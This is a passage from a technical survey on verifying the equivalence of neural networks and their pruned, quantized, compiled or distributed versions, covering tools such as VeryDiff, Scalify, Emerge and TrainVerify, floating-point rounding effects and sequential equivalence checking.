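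On the particle-jet networks, VeryDiff proved 77 δ-Top-1 queries and α,β-CROWN proved 18. Where both tools proved a query, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast. α,β-CROWN obtained some guarantee for ten of the networks, and VeryDiff reached an equal or lower confidence threshold for all ten. For the three networks where the thresholds were equal, both tools succeeded only at 0.9999999, which covers very few inputs, if any.

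The version without tracking proved 73 of these queries, so most of the gap in the number proved again comes from other parts of the tool. Tracking mainly improves speed, and the benefit depends on the threshold. At δ = 0.9, the proof that took VeryDiff 300 seconds with tracking timed out after ten minutes without it, having made four times as many cuts and covered only 19% of the input region. At δ = 0.99, tracking made some proofs up to 677 times as fast.

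The benefit shrinks at both extremes. As δ approaches 0.5, the margin approaches 0 and the check becomes plain Top-1 equivalence. As δ approaches 1, so few inputs remain that separate bounds are often enough. Teuber and colleagues conjecture that the speedup is greatest at some δ between 0.5 and 0.9, which is also where a guarantee would be most useful.

### The effect of retraining

Retraining shifts most weights, so the second term of the update, weight change times activation, appears at nearly every connection. Suppose the weight change in the one-neuron example is larger, so that the changed neuron is ReLU(0.1x) instead of ReLU(0.9x). Tracking then gives a range of −0.9 to 0.9, while separate bounds give −0.1 to 1. Tracking's upper bound is only slightly tighter, and its lower bound is much looser.

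The measurements fit this pattern. Tracking raised the number of ε-equivalence proofs about 15-fold on the digit networks that were only pruned, and less than fivefold on those that had also been retrained. The two sets aren't directly comparable, because the retrained networks had lost 21 or 51 percent of their weights and included larger ones. Still, tracking remained useful after retraining.

The rice networks give clearer evidence because they come in many versions, with up to 90 percent of their neurons removed. The researchers added up the absolute differences between the weights of the two networks in each pair and compared the total with the speedup from tracking. For totals below 20, the median speedup was more than 100-fold, and some proofs were over 1,000 times as fast. For totals above 100, most of the speedup disappeared. Heavier pruning, longer retraining and changes in more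 layers all increase the total.

Differential verification is therefore suited to comparing a network with a lightly updated version of itself. Retraining a network from scratch leaves neurons in matching positions unrelated, so the differences between their values are as large as the values themselves.

### Changing the activation function

Some changes to a network don't alter its weights. In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) studied networks that run on encrypted data, so that a server can process an image without seeing it. The encryption scheme allows addition and multiplication but not comparison with 0, so engineers replace each activation function with a polynomial that approximates it within a fixed range.

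The original network and its polynomial version share all their weights and biases, so the update reduces to W·d. New differences arise only where an activation function and its polynomial disagree. The researchers extended VeryDiff to handle such pairs. They also used neuron ranges from α-CROWN, a relative of α,β-CROWN, wherever these were tighter than VeryDiff's. A general verifier can thus be used as part of differential verification rather than as an alternative to it.

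The table shows the guaranteed bound on the output difference over all permitted inputs. GELU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. The output ranges come from running the GELU networks on sample data.

| Network | Neurons | Typical outputs | Bound, ReLU | Bound, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 layers | 1,024 | −19 to 25 | 2.93 | 0.0003 |
| Digits, 6 layers | 1,536 | −40 to 17 | 9.34 | 0.046 |
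| CIFAR-10 photographs, smaller | 1,692 | −14 to 17 | 49 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, larger | 3,128 | −15 to 20 | 111 | 18.6 |
| Remaining life of aircraft equipment | 10,300 | 0 to 616 | 69 | 9.3 |

These bounds cover every possible image, and no pruned image classifier has come close to that. The small GELU networks are practically interchangeable with their originals. Smooth activation functions do better because a polynomial can approximate them closely but can't reproduce the sharp corner of a ReLU.

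The bound still grows quickly with depth. It is about 150 times as large for the six-layer digit network as for the four-layer one, although both have 256 neurons per layer and use polynomials of the same degree. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, the bound of 18.6 is about as large as the scores, so it can't rule out a different prediction. Measured accuracy fell only from 77.3% to 75.1%, however, so the bound is probably much larger than any difference that occurs on real photographs.

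Kern and colleagues trained all these networks with a penalty on large weights, which tightens the ranges. An engineer who receives a finished network may not have that option.

### Quantized networks

QEBVerif applies the same idea to a network and its quantized version. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues explain in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) that QEBVerif tracks the difference between the two networks from layer to layer instead of subtracting separately computed output ranges. The quantized network takes integer inputs, and a fixed rescaling converts each one to the matching input for the original network. One input therefore still determines both runs, as in a miter.

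Quantization makes the networks differ in two ways. Rounding the weights produces the term (W − W′)·h′. Rounding the activations adds another error in every layer, even where the weights match. If a layer stores its values in steps of 1/16 and rounds to the nearest step, each value shifts by up to 1/32, and the next layer's weights multiply that shift.

Teuber and colleagues describe QEBVerif as both sound and complete, which VeryDiff is not. But QEBVerif's method is specific to quantized networks, so it can't directly check a pruned or retrained network.

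Another approach covers every possible rounding at once. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, let each weight in a layer vary within a small interval and compute all the possible outputs. They tested a digit classifier with five hidden layers, changing one layer at a time. With intervals that match 8-bit rounding in one of the layers, their method proved that the classification stayed safe for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method.

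A single proof of this kind covers every rounded version of that layer, so an engineer could adjust the rounding without checking again. However, the method only tracks the outputs of the altered network and doesn't bound how far they differ from the original network's. The computation it needs grows steeply when several layers vary together, and it doesn't yet model the rounding of activations in fixed-point hardware.

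### Two runs of the same network

Differential verification can also compare two runs of one network on slightly different inputs. This can be used to check global robustness, which requires that no small change to any input in a large region alters a confident prediction. Both runs use the same weights, so the weight-change term disappears from the update formula. But the inputs differ, so the difference does not start at 0 as it does in equivalence checking.

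Athavale and colleagues adapted VeryDiff to this problem in a tool called TwoSafe. The main difficulty was describing two nearby inputs without losing the connection between them. If each lies between 0 and 1 and they differ by at most 0.1, TwoSafe writes them as:

- x = 0.5 + 0.45ε₁ + 0.05ε₂
- y = 0.5 + 0.45ε₁ + 0.05ε₃

The shared variable ε₁ moves both inputs together, and the other two let them differ by up to 0.1. TwoSafe divides the region by splitting the ranges of the ε's, which produces overlapping pieces. Cutting the inputs at 0.5 instead would miss pairs such as 0.49 and 0.51. VeryDiff doesn't have this problem because both networks receive the same input.

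TwoSafe verified an activity-recognition network with 561 sensor inputs and 500 ReLU neurons. For input changes of up to 0.001 and a confidence threshold of 0.6, it proved the property over the whole input range in 1.4 seconds. Proving the property for an ACAS Xu network with six layers of 50 neurons took 182 seconds at a threshold of 0.99 and nearly two hours at 0.7. At 0.6 the tool reached its time limit. The previous method for this property had been tested only on networks with up to 15 ReLU neurons.

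A tool could combine the two settings, because the update formula still holds when both the inputs and the weights differ. For example, it could check whether a changed network still agrees with its reference when a cheaper sensor slightly distorts the input.

Athavale and colleagues also define a symmetric version of global robustness, a relaxation that ignores a changed prediction unless both runs have high confidence. TwoSafe could prove this version on the ACAS Xu network at the confidence threshold of 0.6. The same relaxation could be applied to two networks, where it would ignore a disagreement whenever the changed network has low confidence. That would be reasonable if people review low-confidence predictions anyway.

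### Splitting on the difference

VeryDiff narrows its ranges by splitting the input region, which is inefficient for images. General verifiers can also split on whether a single neuron is on or off. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third option, splitting on whether the difference between two matching neurons is positive or negative, and implements it in a tool called SABRE.

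Suppose the weighted sums of two matching neurons differ by between −0.1 and 0.1. After the ReLU, the difference lies between 0 and its old value. Plotted against the old difference, the possible new differences form two triangles that meet at 0, which linear bounds can't describe exactly. When the old difference is 0, the new one must also be 0, but the linear bounds allow anything from −0.05 to 0.05. Treating positive and negative old differences separately leaves one triangle in each case, which linear bounds can describe exactly.

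In a tiny example, splitting on one neuron's on-off state bounded the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on the difference between the two networks' neuron values bounded it between −0.067 and 0.15. SABRE chooses which difference to split by estimating how much each choice would tighten the output bounds, without solving every possible subproblem.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 global-robustness problems for ACAS Xu, digit, photograph and traffic-sign networks. It solved more problems, and in less time, than methods that split on individual neurons. But SABRE is incomplete, because even when the sign of every difference is known, each neuron may still be on or off, which leaves the exact position within the triangle unknown. A tool could finish the hardest cases by also splitting on individual neurons, which SABRE currently doesn't do.

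SABRE also compares two runs of one network, but the argument about triangles uses only the two values that enter the ReLUs, so it holds equally for neurons in different networks. A version for equivalence checking would need to add terms for the weight and bias changes to SABRE's linear constraints. This seems a natural extension of VeryDiff for pruned image classifiers, where splitting one pixel's range at a time achieves little.

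### Size, depth and architecture

The largest pair in these experiments is the 10,300-neuron network for aircraft equipment and its polynomial version, which share all their weights. For pruned or retrained networks, the largest that Teuber and colleagues used were digit classifiers with three layers of 1,024 neurons, and only for small regions around known images. Their δ-Top-1 proofs over large regions involved networks with at most 160 hidden neurons. The manageable size therefore drops considerably when the weights differ or the region is larger.

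Adding layers hinders tracking more than widening them does. On both the particle-jet and the rice networks, tracking became less useful when the number of hidden layers rose from two to four. Teuber and colleagues think this is probably because deeper pairs of networks differ in more weights and because each layer's approximation errors carry over into the next. They suggest that engineers who plan to verify equivalence make networks wider rather than deeper, although most modern networks are very deep. Kern and colleagues expect loose bounds on the deeper networks common in image classification.

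The two networks must also have the same number of layers, which excludes many distilled networks. If one layer is narrower than its counterpart, the checker can pad it with neurons that always output 0.

If the neurons are in a different order in the two networks, a program has to match them first, as in sweeping. Otherwise the checker would subtract unrelated weights and find large differences even between copies that differ only in that order. The tests covered fully connected and convolutional networks, but not transformers.

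VeryDiff and the other available equivalence tools treat numbers as exact, or at least lack a full argument that rounding can't invalidate a proof. A verifier can round its own bounds outwards, but this doesn't account for rounding inside the two networks when they run. Such errors are unlikely to matter for a tolerance of 1 on a digit classifier's scores, but they matter much more when two programs are supposed to implement the same network, because rounding may then be the only difference between them.

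## Checking two implementations of the same network

Many changes to a network keep the trained weights and replace only the program that runs it. A compiler may combine two operations into one, an engineer may move the model to a faster framework or split it across many processors, and a chip designer may build part of it in hardware. As in logic synthesis, the new version should compute the same function, so a checker that treats arithmetic as exact can require strict equivalence.

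### Why large models come within reach

These programs work on tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as vectors and matrices. In a computation graph, each node is an operation on whole tensors, such as a matrix product or a softmax, and the edges show how data flows between operations. One node can stand for billions of multiplications, so the graph of even a very large model is small compared with the model.

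Two correct implementations of the same network also have many intermediate tensors in common. If a compiler rearranges the arithmetic within layer 5, the outputs of layers 4 and 5 stay the same, and a checker can use them as cut points. Changing the implementation preserves most of these matches, unlike retraining, which removes nearly all of them.

The checker can also ignore what most operations compute. Equal tensors stay equal after a ReLU, whatever the signs of their entries, so unstable neurons no longer cause difficulty. The weights can be variables too, so that one proof covers every input and every set of weights.

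The demand for these checks comes largely from bugs that produce wrong numbers without a crash. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) cites a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks, which found that 24.3% were of this kind. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu et al., 2025) describes one in Megatron-LM, a widely used framework for training language models on many graphics processors (GPUs). When the GPUs shared the table of word vectors, the program looked up the wrong vectors. The training error still looked almost normal, and took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3% from that of a correct run.

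### Merging equal expressions in an e-graph

Suppose one program multiplies an input x by two weight matrices, A and B, and joins the results. A compiler replaces this with a program that joins the matrices first and multiplies once, which is usually faster. Both programs then apply a ReLU.

| Step | Original program | Compiled program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p = xA | C = join(A, B) |
| 2 | q = xB | r = xC |
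| 3 | s = join(p, q) | t = ReLU(r) |
| 4 | u = ReLU(s) | |

For example, let x = (1, 2), and let A and B each have a single column, (3, 1) and (0, 4). The original program computes 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 and 1 × 0 + 2 × 4 = 8, and joins them into (5, 8). In the compiled program, C has the rows (3, 0) and (1, 4), and xC is also (5, 8).

An e-graph can prove that the two programs always agree. It holds the nodes of both and sorts them into classes, where all the nodes in a class have equal values. At first every node has its own class, although the programs share x, A and B. The checker also has a list of rewriting rules, including this one:

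- join(XY, XZ) = X · join(Y, Z)

The left side matches s and the right side matches r, so the checker merges the classes of s and r. Now u and t both apply a ReLU to the same class, so the checker merges their classes too. The two outputs are then in one class, which proves the programs equivalent.

The last merge works like the table of existing nodes in an and-inverter graph, but the e-graph also keeps every form of an expression. Ordinary rewriting replaces an expression and may lose a version that a later rule needs, so the order of the steps matters. Keeping every form removes this problem but can make the graph grow exponentially.

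The method is sound if the rules are correct, but it isn't complete. If the outputs end up in different classes, the programs may really differ, or the list may lack a rule.

### One processor against many

*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, a tool that uses e-graphs to check models that run on several processors. Scalify compares a model's computational graph for one processor with its graph for many.

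Two processors can share the work of computing a matrix product xW if each holds half of x and the matching half of the rows of W. Each processor computes only part of every sum, and an operation called all-reduce then adds the parts and gives every processor the total. To check this, Scalify records facts such as "split along this dimension" or "partial sum" for each pair of tensors, and its rules derive new facts from old ones. One rule turns two suitably split factors into a partial sum, and another turns a partial sum into the full result after an all-reduce. If a programmer forgets the all-reduce, the derivation stops at that point, and Scalify reports the corresponding line of source code.

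Checking rearranged tensors takes more care. The numbers 1 to 6, stored as two rows of three, can be rearranged into three rows of two in more than one way. Transposing gives (1, 4), (2, 5), (3, 6), while refilling the new shape in order gives (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6). A program that uses the wrong one still runs, because the shape is right. A bug of this type in an Amazon framework scrambled the output of attention, the operation a language model uses to combine information from different positions in a text. Scalify gives each dimension a symbol and follows the symbols through every rearrangement, so it can distinguish the two results.

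Scalify limits the e-graph's growth by cutting the graphs at layer boundaries and proving one layer at a time. Language models repeat the same layer many times, so the tool reuses the result whenever a layer has the same structure as an earlier one. It verified Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters in 126 layers, in 2 minutes and 37 seconds on a six-core computer with 16 GB of memory. Without the cuts, it ran out of resources on a model with 8 billion parameters. Verification time depends on the number of layers, but hardly on the size of the tensors or the number of processors.

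Scalify found 17 of 19 known bugs and five new ones in Amazon's frameworks. Cutting at layer boundaries can make Scalify reject a correct program that moves work from one layer to another, but can't make it accept a wrong one. The rules are a more likely source of false proofs, since the researchers wrote them by hand in about 6,500 lines of code.

### Finding the rules automatically

Handwritten rules work well for dividing a model among processors, because there are only a few standard ways to do it. Two frameworks can differ in far more ways. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* presents Emerge, which finds the rules while it compares two programs. It checks models from Hugging Face Transformers, a library of reference implementations, against the versions in vLLM, which runs the same models faster.

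Emerge starts by placing both computation graphs in one e-graph and matching their inputs and weights. In GPT-2, one framework stores a weight matrix as the transpose of the other's. Emerge detects this by comparing the loaded weight values.

The tool then runs both programs on the same input and records the resulting tensor for each class. Two classes whose tensors agree within a tolerance of 0.01 become a candidate pair, much as matching signatures do in sweeping. It also tries simple rearrangements, such as transposing or splitting a tensor, in case the values match in a different layout. It skips pairs that depend on different inputs.

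A candidate pair still needs a justification. If no existing rule connects the two nodes, Emerge traces both back towards the inputs until it reaches a set of classes on which both depend. Replacing those classes with variables gives a new rule. In GPT-2, this produces:

- linear(a, transpose(c), b) = addmm(b, a, c)

Both sides of the rule compute ac + b, using different PyTorch operations. In the model, a is the output of a normalization step, but the rule omits this detail because the two sides are equal without it. This makes the rule more general, so it can be reused for later layers.

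Emerge checks each rule before using it. It gives rules made of simple arithmetic and rearrangements to the SMT solver Z3, along with any condition on the tensor shapes. For example, cutting a tensor into pieces of width 512 is the same as cutting it into three equal pieces only if its width is 1,536. Z3 can't handle opaque kernels, which are fast low-level programs whose formulas don't appear in the graph, so Emerge checks rules that contain them by comparing both sides on random inputs of suitable shapes.

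Each accepted rule lets the tool merge two classes, and the merge spreads through the graph as in the small example. Emerge reports equivalence when the final outputs share a class. It did so for correct pairs from five model families: GPT-2, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi. It took from 11 seconds for the smallest model to 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters.

These verdicts are not complete proofs, because Z3 proved only 64 of the 86 rule instances that Emerge generated across the five models. The other 22 only passed random tests. They include rules for attention, which all five models use, so each verdict probably depends on at least one unproved rule. None of the unproved rules led to a known mistake, but a random test could easily miss a kernel that fails only on unusual inputs.

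*LARK* (2026) suggests a way to fill this gap. It uses language-model agents to prove properties of individual GPU kernels in the proof-checking language Lean, with a spending limit of $50 to $200 per verification. If such agents could prove all 22 tested rule instances within that limit, the proofs would cost at most $4,400 in total, and many of them could be reused for other models.

Emerge also found 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new ones. One new bug was that some of the faster attention kernels ignored a GPT-2 setting that scales the attention scores. Another was that vLLM lacked a correction that the first Qwen model applies to long inputs.

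Two of the three missed bugs were in branches of the program that the test inputs never triggered. Emerge's graph contains only the operations that ran, whereas a circuit contains the gates for every case, so a miter covers them all. The problem is worse for models that send each word to a different group of "expert" neurons, because the choice of group depends on the input.

### Proving a training plan in stages

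*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver instead of an e-graph. It checks the plan for a whole training step, including the calculation of gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights), against the same step on a single processor. The framework that creates the plan also records which part of which tensor each GPU holds, so TrainVerify doesn't have to search for matching points.

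The tool cuts both graphs wherever this record links two tensors. For each stage between cuts, it assumes the inputs match and uses Z3 to prove that the outputs match. It can check many stages at once, because it assumes the result of the previous stage instead of waiting for the proof. If every proof succeeds, all the assumptions hold and the whole plan is correct.

Even one stage can contain millions of numbers, which is far too many for Z3. TrainVerify shrinks the tensors to the smallest shapes that preserve the structure of the computation. A sum of 4,096 products divided between two GPUs might become a sum of four:

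- one processor: c = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + a₄b₄
- GPU 1: r₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂
- GPU 2: r₂ = a₃b₃ + a₄b₄
- after the all-reduce: r₁ + r₂

Z3 can easily prove that c = r₁ + r₂ for all real numbers. If the all-reduce is missing, it instead checks whether c = r₁ on the first GPU and finds a counterexample, such as a₃ = b₃ = 1 with all other values 0, where c = 1 but r₁ = 0.

A proof for the small tensors is enough because most operations compute every output entry with the same formula. A matrix product, for instance, applies one formula to different rows and columns. If two programs agree on one entry for all inputs, their formulas must be the same up to the order of the inputs. The positions of those inputs change linearly from one output entry to the next, so checking one step along each dimension determines the pattern for the whole tensor. Sums need a separate argument by induction, starting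 from two terms. Operations without a uniform formula, such as looking up word vectors or selecting the largest scores, need special treatment.

TrainVerify took 8 hours to verify a plan for training Llama3-405B on 8,192 GPUs, and 9 hours to verify one for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Zulkifli and colleagues write that TrainVerify takes days on the 405-billion-parameter model, but even the 8 hours that Lu and colleagues report is about 180 times as long as Scalify took. The comparison is inexact because Scalify's tests covered only running a model, not training it. Eight hours on one machine is little computation compared with weeks of training on thousands of GPUs.

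The tool detected all 14 faulty plans that the researchers recreated from real bugs, each within a minute on a smaller model. It also found new errors in the framework it was built for. In one, the plan split a text among GPUs but did not split the table that encodes each word's position, so each GPU treated its piece as the beginning of the text.

### Tests with a tolerance

Jiang and colleagues decided against using a solver in their tool, TTrace. They argue that a checker can't trace custom GPU kernels into formulas, and that reasoning about exponentials and other nonlinear functions would take too long. TTrace instead runs a training step on one GPU and again on several, and compares the intermediate tensors.

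The two runs round numbers differently, so it is hard to decide how large a difference indicates a bug. TTrace first runs the single-GPU program twice, once with the normal input and once with an input changed by about the smallest relative amount that the number format can represent. The change in each tensor between these runs shows how strongly the model amplifies rounding errors, and TTrace uses this change to set the tolerance for that tensor. In the researchers' examples, bugs caused errors about 100 times as large as rounding did.

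If many tensors differ, TTrace gives each part of both programs the same fresh input, which keeps an early error from spreading and identifies the faulty part. It found the word-vector bug in 54 seconds, while training until the curves separated took 6 hours and 40 minutes. In total, it detected 11 known bugs and 3 new ones.

TTrace gives no proof, because it tests only one batch of data. Its theoretical justification also assumes that layers barely amplify small changes, but Jiang and colleagues prove this for transformer layers only at the start of training. Unlike TrainVerify, however, TTrace runs the real kernels with real rounding.

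Amazon uses a similar method in production. In *Plumbline*, a gradient fails the test if its error exceeds four times the larger of two noise levels. One is the difference between two runs of the same program, and the other is the difference between low-precision and high-precision runs of the reference. In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems across three frameworks and five models, 32 of which gave no error message. Wen and colleagues also deliberately insert faults where a tolerance might be too generous, to make sure the check catches them.

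| Tool | Comparison | Does it give a proof? | Example of running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrainVerify | one GPU and many, training | yes, over the real numbers | 8 h, 405 billion parameters |
| Scalify | one processor and many, running a model | yes, over the real numbers, if its handwritten rules are correct | 2 min 37 s, 405 billion parameters |
| Emerge | two frameworks, running a model | partly, since it only tests some rules | 5 min 50 s, 12 billion parameters |
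| TTrace | one GPU and many, training | no | 54 s to find one bug |

### From PyTorch to logic gates

A chip designer needs to check that a circuit made of gates computes the same function as a network written in software. *EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates both into a shared intermediate language, builds a standard miter, and passes it to a SAT or SMT solver.

The neural-network example is the dot product of two vectors, each with two 8-bit whole numbers. The specification is a few lines of PyTorch. The implementation is a set of gates that the synthesis program Yosys generated from a handwritten hardware description. With an 8-bit output, the solver returned UNSAT, which proves that the gates compute the same function as the PyTorch program.

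When the researchers widened both outputs to 32 bits, the solver returned SAT. The cause was sign extension, in which a circuit copies a number's sign bit into the new bits when it widens the number. In 8 bits, −1 is 11111111. Filling the new bits with 1s keeps the value at −1, but filling them with 0s changes it to 255. Multiplying either version by 1 gives the same last 8 bits, so a check of an 8-bit output can't detect the mistake.

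This design is very small, with 32 input bits and two multiplications, while a single neuron in a digit classifier can have 784 multiplications. Zhu and colleagues also proved that two different sorting algorithms agree on eight 8-bit numbers, but they give no running times. Since SAT solvers have great difficulty with even a pair of 16-bit multipliers, a complete network layer would probably need the staged proofs and shape reduction that work for computation graphs. Shape reduction would have to change, because a fixed-width sum that never overflows with two terms can overflow with 784.

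### Why correct programs give different bits

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the result of every operation. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. Between 2²⁴ (16,777,216) and 2²⁵, it can represent only even integers, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216.

As a result, floating-point addition is not associative. Suppose the four products in the TrainVerify example are 16,777,216, 0, 1 and 1. One processor adds them from left to right, and each 1 disappears in the rounding:

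- ((16,777,216 + 0) + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216

Two GPUs add them in pairs:

- (16,777,216 + 0) + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

Z3's proof that the two programs are equal is correct for real numbers, but the programs print different results because floating-point arithmetic rounds, not because either has a bug. Many networks use even shorter formats, where rounding causes these differences at much smaller numbers. The 16-bit format BF16 keeps 8 binary digits, so adding 1 to 256 a hundred times gives 256, while adding the hundred 1s together first and then adding the total to 256 gives 356.

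A miter that required identical bits would therefore reject the output of many correct compilers. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) makes the same point about language-model services. Combining operations or dividing a sum into different chunks changes the order of the arithmetic, and an exact algebraic identity doesn't show how large the resulting error is. The order can also depend on how many requests the server handles together, so the same request may produce different bits at different times.

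For a language model, a difference in the last digit can change a whole answer. The model repeatedly scores every possible next word. If the top two words have almost the same score, rounding can decide which one the model picks, and every word after it may differ too.

### Proofs that don't cover the running program

Most neural network verifiers analyze networks using real arithmetic, and many also round their own calculations. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that someone can exploit the resulting errors. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on a mixed-integer solver, and ran the same image classifier in PyTorch in five ways, two on CPUs and three on GPUs.

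Their search has three steps:

1. Darken a normal image until the verifier can only just prove that no small change alters its class.
2. Ask the verifier for the permitted change that comes closest to altering the class.
3. Add tiny random changes, around 0.0000002 per pixel, until the real program chooses another class.

The resulting image is inside the region where the verifier had "proved" that the class never changes. Rounding errors differ between implementations, so each needs its own search. Winograd convolution, one of the GPU methods, is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors.

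This attack needs an input extremely close to a boundary between classes, which ordinary users will rarely encounter. The danger is greater if the attacker also supplies the network. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* describes networks built so that their real robustness differs from the verifier's result. Following the arithmetic above, a few neurons can compute (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216, which is always 1 over the real numbers but 0 in a program that adds from left to right. If the network uses this value as a switch, users get a different behavior from the one the verifier analyzed. Two deployments that add in different orders could also behave differently from each other, even though they can be proved equivalent over the real numbers.

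### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to include all possible rounding errors in the proof. For a sum of n products in any order, the error is at most about n × u times the sum of the products' absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. With 784 products in the 32-bit format, the bound is about 0.005% of that sum, small enough for a tolerance such as ε to cover easily. With all arithmetic in BF16, it would be about 300%, which is useless. The errors also add up from layer to layer, so the bounds become loose in deep networks. Jia and Rinard note that some verifiers already include such bounds for direct sums, but nobody had tested how well the approach extends to methods such as Winograd convolution.

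*FlashProve-Next* applies this idea to one operation at a time. For each operation, it lists the permitted ways to order the arithmetic and gives an error bound that covers all of them. The program can use any listed order without a new proof. However, someone has to derive a bound for each family of orders and show that every kernel stays within it.

Integer addition gives the same result in any order unless a number overflows, which is why Jia and Rinard recommend quantized networks. Quantization reduces accuracy somewhat, and a solver then has to reason about fixed-point arithmetic bit by bit.

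An engineer can also fix the order of the floating-point operations so that every run gives the same bits, though the results can still differ from the real-number values in a proof. With a fixed order, the program can't always use the fastest arrangement. *Recovering Parallelism under Fixed Numerical References in Quantized LLM Decoders (2026)* measured this slowdown on a language model with 32 billion parameters. When a group of four queries crossed a boundary in memory, a simple method split it into three and one to preserve the reference result. A better method kept the group together, still matched the reference, and cut the time for that step by about 22%. Where no group crossed a boundary, the two methods were about equally fast.

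A service running a language model might not need to fix the order of every operation. If rounding changes each score by less than ε, the chosen word can change only when the top score leads by less than 2ε. The service could use its fastest program for most words and repeat the calculation in a fixed order only for these close decisions. How much computation this saves would depend on how often close decisions occur and how small an ε somebody can prove.

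## Circuits with memory and networks that process sequences

Most of the comparisons so far treated each input on its own. But most chips have memory, so an output can depend on inputs from thousands of steps earlier. The same is true of networks that process speech, sensor readings or text. Two such circuits or networks are equivalent if, starting from their initial states, they give the same sequence of outputs for every sequence of inputs, however long. Sequential equivalence checking is the problem of deciding whether two designs meet this definition.

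### Matching the registers

A chip stores each bit of its memory in a register. At every tick of a clock, combinational logic computes new values for all the registers from their old values and the current inputs. The values of all the registers together are the circuit's state.

A circuit that reports whether it has received an odd number of 1s needs only one register, s, and therefore has two states:

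- s starts at 0
- the next s is s XOR x, where x is the current input
- the output is s

Suppose a synthesis program renames the register t and computes its next value as (t AND NOT x) OR (NOT t AND x). The checker can prove the two circuits equivalent without trying any input sequences. Both registers start at 0, and the checker uses an ordinary miter to prove that if s and t are equal before a step, they are equal after it. By induction, the registers are always equal, and so are the outputs.

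The same argument works for any two designs whose registers correspond, because the checker can treat each matched pair as one extra input. In *State-of-the-Art in Equivalence Checking*, Kunz lists three ways to find the pairs. The user can supply them, or a program can match registers by name or by function.

Matching registers by function resembles sweeping. The program puts all the registers in one class, gives every register in a class the same value, and simulates one step. Registers whose next values differ can't match, so the program puts them in separate classes. In Kunz's example with eight registers, a to h, the first simulation leaves the classes {a, b, f, h}, {c, e} and {d, g}. The second splits {a, b, f, h} into {a, h} and {b, f}, which completes the matching. As in sweeping, a SAT solver or decision diagrams must then confirm the pairs.

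Kunz reports that combinational checkers can handle a million gates or more, but lists sequential checking as an open problem. Vendors have since released sequential checkers, although checking is still much easier when the two circuits' registers can be matched.

### When the registers do not match

A third version of the circuit uses two registers, u and v, which both start at 0. If x = 1, the next u is NOT v and the next v is the current u. If x = 0, neither changes. The output is u XOR v. The table shows what happens when every input is 1.

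| 1s received | s | u | v | u XOR v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither u nor v always equals s, so there is nothing to match. If the checker lets all three registers vary freely, it can choose s = 0, u = 1 and v = 0 and report a difference that never occurs. It needs a relation between the two states, in this case s = u XOR v, and three proofs:

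- The relation holds at the start, because 0 = 0 XOR 0.
- Every step preserves it. If x = 0, nothing changes. If x = 1, s flips, and u XOR v becomes (NOT v) XOR u, which also flips.
- It makes the outputs equal.

Each proof is again a combinational query. The hard part is finding the relation, because "the outputs are equal" is often too weak. For example, suppose two copies of a circuit each pass input bits through a chain of three registers and output each bit three steps later. If the outputs are equal at one step, then the last registers match, but the earlier registers might differ. The outputs would then differ one or two steps later, so the relation has to require that all three pairs of corresponding registers match.

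In *Property Checking By Logic Relaxation*, Goldberg (2016) explains that this gap can be arbitrarily large in circuits with long delays, so methods that start from the output condition and gradually strengthen it may be slow. Goldberg proposes disconnecting the two circuits' inputs and computing which pairs of states become reachable only because the inputs are disconnected. For two identical circuits, excluding those pairs can give exactly the relation "the states are equal". The algorithms this method needs for simplifying logical formulas were still too slow in 2016.

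In the worst case, sequential equivalence checking is PSPACE-complete, so it is probably harder than the coNP-complete problem for circuits without memory.

### States made of real numbers

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time. Its memory is a vector of real numbers, the hidden state h, which it updates with the same weights at every step:

- hₜ = σ(W·hₜ₋₁ + U·xₜ + b)

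Here xₜ is the current input and σ is an activation function, often tanh. If two networks differ only in the order of their neurons, induction works as it does for circuits, because the relation "h′ is h in the new order" holds at the start and every step preserves it.

Retraining or rounding the weights leaves only an approximate relation, such as "matching neurons differ by at most r". Induction then requires that a difference of at most r before a step is still at most r after it. Let dₜ be the bound on the difference after t steps, and suppose that each step multiplies the old difference by a and adds 0.01 because of the changed weights:

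- dₜ = a·dₜ₋₁ + 0.01, with d₀ = 0

| Steps | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1 | 1,378 |

For a = 0.5, the relation with r = 0.02 works because 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.02. One proof then covers sequences of any length. If a is 1 or more, no r works. Since tanh outputs lie between −1 and 1, the true difference can't exceed 2, but that bound is useless because it holds for any two tanh outputs.

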